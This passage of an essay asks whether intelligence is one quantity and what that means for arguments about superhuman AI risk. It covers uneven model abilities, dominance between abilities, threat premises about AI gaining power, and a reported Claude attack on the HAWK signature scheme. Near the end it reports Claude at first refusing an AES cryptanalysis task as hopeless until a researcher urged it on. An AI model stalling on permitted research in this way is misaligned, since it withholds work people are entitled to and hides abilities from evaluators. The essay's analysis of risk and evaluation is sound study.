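Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument weakens the case based on exam results. An olympiad medal is good evidence of wider ability in a teenager, but for a model it is mainly evidence of skill at olympiad problems. Chen and colleagues cite several kinds of achievement, not just one exam, but most involve short tasks with clear questions. The AI-run shop's losses suggest that success at such tasks is a poor predictor of performance over months of independent work.

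Whether missing abilities disqualify a system from being called generally intelligent depends on what the label is for. The American patient Henry Molaison lost the ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, yet he still scored above average on IQ tests. Few people would deny that he had general intelligence, but his amnesia would have made him unsuited to managing a project. Chen and colleagues can therefore be right to call current models generally intelligent, even though those models can't replace a typical employee.

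### Do the gaps match theories of human intelligence?

Gardner's intelligences don't fit the results above well. If they divided AI as he thinks they divide people, a model's strengths should follow subject matter, such as logic, space or other people. But models have been far better at solving mathematical problems than at inventing training techniques, although both rely on logical-mathematical intelligence.

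How a question is presented can also matter more than its subject. Haznitrama and colleagues gave nine people abstract pattern puzzles written in symbols. They got about 44 percent right, while people in another study who saw pictures got 81 percent right. AI models did better with text than with pictures. In the test of searching boxes for hidden tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 from pictures alone and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information.

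The box test is also evidence against a match with human mental modules, because people and models failed at different parts of it. People mainly struggled to remember which boxes they had opened, and they did almost perfectly when they could see that history. The models always had the history, but several still scored near zero on the hardest picture version.

Sternberg's division into analytical, creative and practical abilities fits better. Models excel at calculation, but the shop's losses and the low scores on office processes look like weak practical ability. But a simpler explanation also covers cases that his theory doesn't.

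In the later stages of training, developers often have a model attempt a problem many times. A program checks each answer, and the model is adjusted to make successful attempts more likely. This works well for mathematics and programming, where a check may take seconds. Even at a minute per check, a program can grade 1,440 attempts a day. Feedback is far slower for a task like managing a shop, where if it takes four months to see whether the manager is competent, there are only three results a year.

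If AI systems do best where such checks are available, they should succeed at some creative work, including mathematical discovery, where a proof checker can confirm even a surprising result. They should also have poor "taste" in choosing physics problems, a partly analytical task with no agreed answer. The failure to invent a training technique is harder to explain this way, because developers can measure whether a technique works. But each measurement requires an expensive experiment, so a model gets little practice.

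The same explanation may account for guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so training on such scores encourages guessing. If a wrong answer loses one point instead, the same guess averages 0.1 - 0.9, or -0.8 points, and "I don't know" scores better.

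Training data matters too. Hendrycks and colleagues note that GPT-5's best areas, such as knowledge, writing and mathematics, are those with vast amounts of such data. More data of the same kind wouldn't give a typical model lasting memory, because its connection strengths stay fixed while people use it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a component that keeps adjusting these strengths as the model gains experience.

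None of this evidence comes from a controlled experiment, and the choice of tests exaggerates the pattern. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, which are also the tasks developers can most easily train for. A better test would be to choose a task models do badly, develop an easy and reliable way to check their answers, and train them on it. If models are uneven because some tasks are easier to check than others, the weakness should shrink even if the task calls for practical or creative ability.

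## Whether superhuman AI requires intelligence to be one quantity

AI systems with such uneven abilities are hard to rank against people. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog The Technium, that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions.

Much of Kelly's evidence comes from animals. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, and nobody has managed to rank a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. He accepts that machines will beat people at many kinds of thinking, as calculators already do. But he expects that "no one entity will do all we do better", because designers always face trade-offs, and a general-purpose tool does each job worse than a specialised one. He points out that no single machine beats an average person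 at every physical task, even though machines as a class can outrun and outlift any human.

The Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten replied in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). He takes no side on whether human intelligence has one dimension or many, but denies that having many would make comparisons meaningless. His example is centre field in baseball, which requires running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is better than Felten at all of these, and so is a better centre fielder. If machine intelligence also has many dimensions, he expects machines to overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another.

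Felten's example is a case of *dominance*, in which one side is at least as good at everything and better at something. Dominance is more common when abilities correlate. If we compare two random people on five independent abilities, the chance that one of them is better at all five is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16. If the abilities all correlate at 0.5 and follow a bell curve, the chance is 1 in 3. (The five differences between the two people then behave like five independent random numbers minus a sixth that they share. They are all positive only if the sixth is the smallest and all negative only if it is the largest, each with a chance of 1 in 6.) With 20 abilities, the chance is about 1 in 500,000 if they are independent and 1 in 10 if they correlate at 0.5.

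The positive manifold may therefore be why it feels natural to call one person smarter than another. But Felten's comparison doesn't depend on the manifold, because a machine could be ahead at 20 unrelated things if its builders had worked on each one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that one mind can be smarter than another without being better at every skill in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If one sibling composes better music and the other writes better novels, Yudkowsky and Soares see no obvious way to say who is smarter. But if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand, they find it silly to insist that the siblings are equally smart. This comparison depends on how skills are counted, and anyone can split one skill into a thousand. They avoid this problem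 with their other point, that the argument about risk requires only that AI surpass humans at skills of great practical importance.

### Five abilities and four competitors

The scores below are invented. System A is a specialist in mathematics and hacking, while System B is good at everything.

| | Human expert | Human organisation | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 | 70 | 95 | 80 |
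| Hacking | 40 | 70 | 95 | 75 |
| Persuasion | 50 | 70 | 30 | 75 |
| Long-term planning | 60 | 75 | 20 | 70 |
| Physical work | 70 | 90 | 5 | 75 |

System B dominates the expert, so it is the more capable of the two whatever weight each ability is given. Kelly's trade-offs don't prevent this. B's builders may have given up some mathematical ability to make it more persuasive, which would explain why A beats it at mathematics. But B has 375 points in total and the expert has 270, so B can lose points in some abilities and still beat the expert in all of them.

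Neither B nor the organisation dominates the other, and System A neither dominates anyone nor is dominated. For these pairs, the ranking depends on the weights:

| Weights | Expert | Organisation | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 54 | 75 | 49 | 75 |
| Physical work ignored, the rest equal | 50 | 71 | 60 | 75 |
| Physical work 50%, the rest equal | 60 | 81 | 33 | 75 |
| Mathematics and hacking 40% each, persuasion 10%, the other two 5% each | 48 | 71 | 80 | 77 |

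System A comes last when the abilities are weighted equally and first when mathematics and hacking count most. Kelly is right that "smarter" has no definite meaning when we compare A with the expert, but wrong about B and the expert. The averages also assume that ten points of mathematics are worth as much as ten points of persuasion. Dominance doesn't need this assumption, because it only requires ranking them on each ability separately.

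We also have to choose which humans to compare a machine with. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools. System B, for example, is superhuman compared with the expert but not with the organisation. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, adds in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that the relevant rivals are humans using the latest AI tools, and that these humans' abilities keep rising. These are good reasons to say which humans we mean, but not to stop comparing machines with humans.

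### One ability above a threshold

A system can be dangerous without a high average. Suppose an attacker needs a score of at least 90 at mathematics to break the codes that protect a country's banks. System A is the only one in the table that can break them, although it has the lowest average when all abilities count equally. A plans too badly to do much with this ability alone, but it could work with the expert, who can plan. If each does what it is better at, their combined scores are 95, 95, 50, 60 and 70, which average 74, almost the same as the organisation's average.

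A real case from July 2026 resembles this one, except that the purpose was research. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message or website is genuine, and its designers meant it to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review as a candidate for a US government standard. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

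HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an efficient way to find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would make an attack possible, but they had not shown whether such a symmetry could be found. Claude found one. For the small version, HAWK-256, this cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security, but HAWK would lose much of the efficiency that made it attractive. According to The Hacker News (2026), the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published it.

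The researcher who worked with Claude had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Claude's ability in that one field thus made up for the researcher's lack of expertise, as with System A and the expert.

But Claude's lead over human experts was small. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that a human reached similar results later that week. The cryptographer Daan van Gent, who had made progress towards an attack himself, believes only one modest step was missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, thinks finding the right direction is harder than taking the last step. Even a small lead, though, is enough for a thief who finds a flaw in a code that people rely on.

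### Four premises about ability

The argument that superhuman AI would be dangerous has one part about goals, which is that AI may want things that conflict with what people want, and another about ability. Only the part about ability could depend on whether intelligence is one quantity. It has four premises:

| Premise | Sense of "general" | *g* theory | Multiple intelligences | Modularity | Ecological rationality |
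|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds humans at the abilities that confer power | Breadth | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Undercuts it where events are unpredictable |
| Gains in some abilities bring gains in others | Single mechanism, or at least shared parts | Supports it weakly | Undercuts it | Undercuts it unless modules share parts | Undercuts it in part |
| Ability can go well past the human range | None | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Undercuts it where events are unpredictable |
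| One system or team can combine its abilities towards a goal | None; it concerns coordination | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |

Shared variation, the sense of "general" that psychologists measure, doesn't appear in any of the premises. It is at most evidence for the second.

### Which abilities confer power

None of the four theories identifies the abilities that confer power. *g* ranks people against one another, so it can't show whether a machine is ahead of them all. If the mind consists of separate intelligences or modules, AI developers can still build the ones that confer power. Gigerenzer's theory is more of a problem for the case for superhuman AI. If power depends on predicting wars and rivals' plans, and elaborate methods can't predict these better than simple rules do, a great intellect will be less of an advantage than it seems. AI forecasters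 have caught up with the best humans, but nobody knows how much better they can get.

Grace doubts that individual intelligence explains human power. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob benefits from knowledge accumulated over generations, and from banks and the internet, which help people coordinate. Grace also argues that geniuses live much like everyone else in their own society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. We therefore shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than one person to make better weapons than a whole society can.

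This is a good argument against one slightly superhuman machine quickly taking over the world, but like Henrich's point about accumulated culture, it is weaker against many machines. Grace guesses that AI systems are better than humans at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, though she notes their power would also depend on whether people employ them, listen to them and give them rights. Companies can also run many copies of a system. A thousand projects as expensive as the HAWK attack would cost about $100 million, which a large technology company can afford.

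Grace also mentions an exception, for problems where adding more people doesn't help. If several people can solve mathematical problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10, the first AI to do so passes the best human and the whole of humanity at the same moment. Codebreaking may be such a field, because a million people who can't find the flaw are little better than one, but building weapons is not, because it also takes factories and workers.

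### Gains that spread from one ability to another

The second premise comes closest to requiring that intelligence be one quantity. If *g* has a common cause in people, machines might have one too, but this is only an analogy. The dominant factor in AI benchmark scores is more direct evidence of a common cause, although developers' separate work on many abilities could also produce such a factor. According to Gardner, progress in logic shouldn't help a system understand people. A modular system would improve one part at a time, except where its modules shared components, as some parts of language models do. A heuristic that suits one environment may fail in another.

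If intelligence is not one quantity, AI developers would have to develop hacking, persuasion and planning separately. That would take longer, and progress in one would give little warning of progress in the others. But it wouldn't remove the danger, because companies can make money from all three and so have a reason to develop each.

Gains can also spread between abilities that have nothing in common. K. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, points out that AI can take over the tasks that make up AI research. An AI that is good only at AI research could help its builders improve a chemistry program and then a persuasion program, even if the two programs shared no parts. This could lead to a feedback loop in which AI keeps producing better AI. Grace warns that such a loop may be slow. In 2017, Kelly saw no sign that AI's performance was growing exponentially, although the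 resources going into it were. He expected an explosion of new kinds of mind rather than of intelligence.

An article in The New Atlantis endorsed Kelly's essay and predicted that, if he was right, AI researchers' commitment to general intelligence would hold them back, and they would produce interesting machines only when they abandoned it. This prediction has held up badly, because the broadest AI systems came from training large networks on text about a wide range of subjects. Their success shows that researchers needn't build each ability separately, though it doesn't prove that the systems have a single underlying ability.

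### Room above the human range

Kelly objects that every physical quantity we know of is finite, and asks why humans couldn't already be at or near the maximum of intelligence. But a limit can be very far away. Speed is limited too, and light travels about 25 million times faster than the best sprinters. The premise requires only that the limit be far enough above us to matter, and we can ask whether it is for each ability separately. *g* doesn't help answer this, because we can't use the IQ scale to determine what minds above the human range could do.

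Grace calls this room *headroom* and expects it to vary between tasks. Noughts and crosses has none, and the design of forks has little, since she thinks forks are already about 95 percent as good as they can be. Nobody can forecast chaotic systems such as the weather very far ahead. She expects more headroom where humans use inefficient methods, as they did for arithmetic before calculators. HAWK had headroom that its reviewers hadn't found in two years.

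In a contest, even a small lead can be valuable. A chess player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent, which is far from perfect play but enough to win most matches. The advantage disappears if the opponent improves equally, so headroom is most dangerous when only one side can use it. Grace imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing brilliant AI defence lawyers, with trials turning out much as before.

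### Many narrow systems acting as one

The last premise requires coordination, which either a single mind or a group of specialists can have. Drexler argues that broad abilities normally come from specialists. A chemical company employs chemists, accountants and engineers, who learn their trades separately because knowing one trade helps little with the others. He expects AI to develop similarly, as a growing collection of *services* such as translation, engineering design and scientific inquiry.

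A collection like this needs a way to match each request to the right service. Drexler suggests representing requests and services as lists of numbers, so that similar ones are close together. Suppose the first number stands for language and the second for vision. A request to describe an X-ray might be (0.6, 0.8), a translation service (1, 0) and a service that describes pictures (0.7, 0.7). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives a similarity of 0.6 for the translation service and 0.98 for the picture service, so the request goes to the picture service. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers. If no existing service is close enough, the request goes to a service that develops a new service for it.

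Drexler considers a broad, integrated set of services that can keep extending itself to be general artificial intelligence, even though it isn't a single agent. He thinks this makes AI easier to control, because people can give each service a limited task and check its work. But he warns that such services could empower bad actors and help people build dangerous agents. The fourth premise can therefore be true without a single superintelligent mind, if people or other programs direct the services towards one goal.

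Drexler found it hard to imagine a single system generalising across all human knowledge, but language models have since come much closer to this than he expected. His picture fits teams of AI agents better. In the HAWK project, one copy of Claude rejected the key idea as infeasible, and another found a way to make it work. They exchanged messages until they agreed they had an effective attack.

Human organisations also combine specialists to pursue goals, and in the table above the organisation dominates the expert. Grace observes that if we replace "AI" with "corporation" in the usual argument about risk, it seems to prove that corporations will destroy the world. Corporations do cause harm, but few people think they will end humanity. She concludes that the argument needs a premise about what makes AI different. One plausible difference is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse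 orders, resign or talk to the police. A company staffed by AI systems might lack these restraints, but that would be a difference in loyalty and control rather than intelligence.

### What realists and pluralists worry about

Oldenburg and colleagues argue that researchers' views of what intelligence is lead them to different priorities. Realists, who believe in a single universal capacity, see superintelligence as the main risk and look for safety methods that work everywhere. Pluralists pay more attention to present harms, such as misinformation and lost jobs, and prefer separate safeguards for healthcare, driving and education. Realists also tend to favour regulation based on how capable a system is, while pluralists tend to favour separate rules for each use.

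Researchers may well tend to divide this way, but the connection is mostly not a logical one. Yudkowsky and Soares fear human extinction even though they agree that intelligence consists of multiple skills, which they say overlap substantially. Goldfeder and colleagues deny that general intelligence exists, but they want to build AI that surpasses humans at everything important. Conversely, a realist could believe in a universal scale and think humans are already near the top.

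Realists and pluralists both need further assumptions to reach their usual conclusions. Oldenburg and colleagues write that on the realist view, advanced systems will necessarily develop coherent goals. This doesn't follow from our being able to rank systems on one scale, since the top-ranked system could still only answer questions. Pluralists who dismiss superintelligence have to assume that nobody will combine enough separate abilities to make a dangerous system. A biased algorithm in a criminal court harms people whether intelligence is one quantity or several.

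If all comparisons between different kinds of mind were meaningless, as the strictest version of pluralism holds, then the claim that AI exceeds humans at persuasion or codebreaking would be meaningless too, and the first premise would fail. This version is hard to believe, because an attack on HAWK either recovers the secret key or doesn't, whatever kind of mind devised it.

A law can combine the two views. Oldenburg and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act as an example of the pluralist approach because it classifies risks by how people use a system. But the Act also presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk, whatever its use.

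### One index or a test for each danger

A single index is a poor safety test for a system like A. A regulator who examined only systems with an average above 60 would investigate B but not A, although only A can break the banks' codes. Separate tests, each with its own threshold, would catch A. One such test is CryptanalysisBench, which Anthropic built with academics from three universities to measure how well AI systems can attack ciphers.

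An index is still useful for deciding which systems to test first. The Epoch Capabilities Index has a median correlation of 0.90 with individual benchmarks. At that correlation, the typical error in predicting a benchmark score from the index is 44 percent of the standard deviation of the scores (the square root of 1 - 0.90²). For the benchmark with the lowest correlation, 0.46, the error is 89 percent, which is hardly better than guessing the average score. The index is most likely to miss systems that are dangerous because of one specialized ability.

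*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues that intelligence is too unstable a concept to be a good basis for evaluating AI. Testers can work without the concept, but they still need a list of dangers to test for. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) shows how a pluralist might draw up such a list by linking risks to intelligences like Gardner's. For example, it connects weak interpersonal ability with flattery and manipulation, and intrapersonal ability with how well a model can identify the limits of its knowledge. Any such list can leave out a danger that nobody has thought of, and a sudden rise in a general index would be a reason to look for dangers missing from the list.

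Separate tests can also miss dangers that require two abilities together, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software and then hiding the resulting theft for months. Testers therefore need to assess the system on whole tasks as well as single skills, and to let it work with other programs and with non-experts.

They also have to make sure that the system tries, because a test that ends when the system refuses can miss an ability it has. When a researcher at Anthropic first asked Claude to improve on known attacks against AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, Claude wouldn't engage with the problem because it considered success impossible. After several messages urging it to look for something new, it found an attack on a weakened version of AES, with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10, that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.
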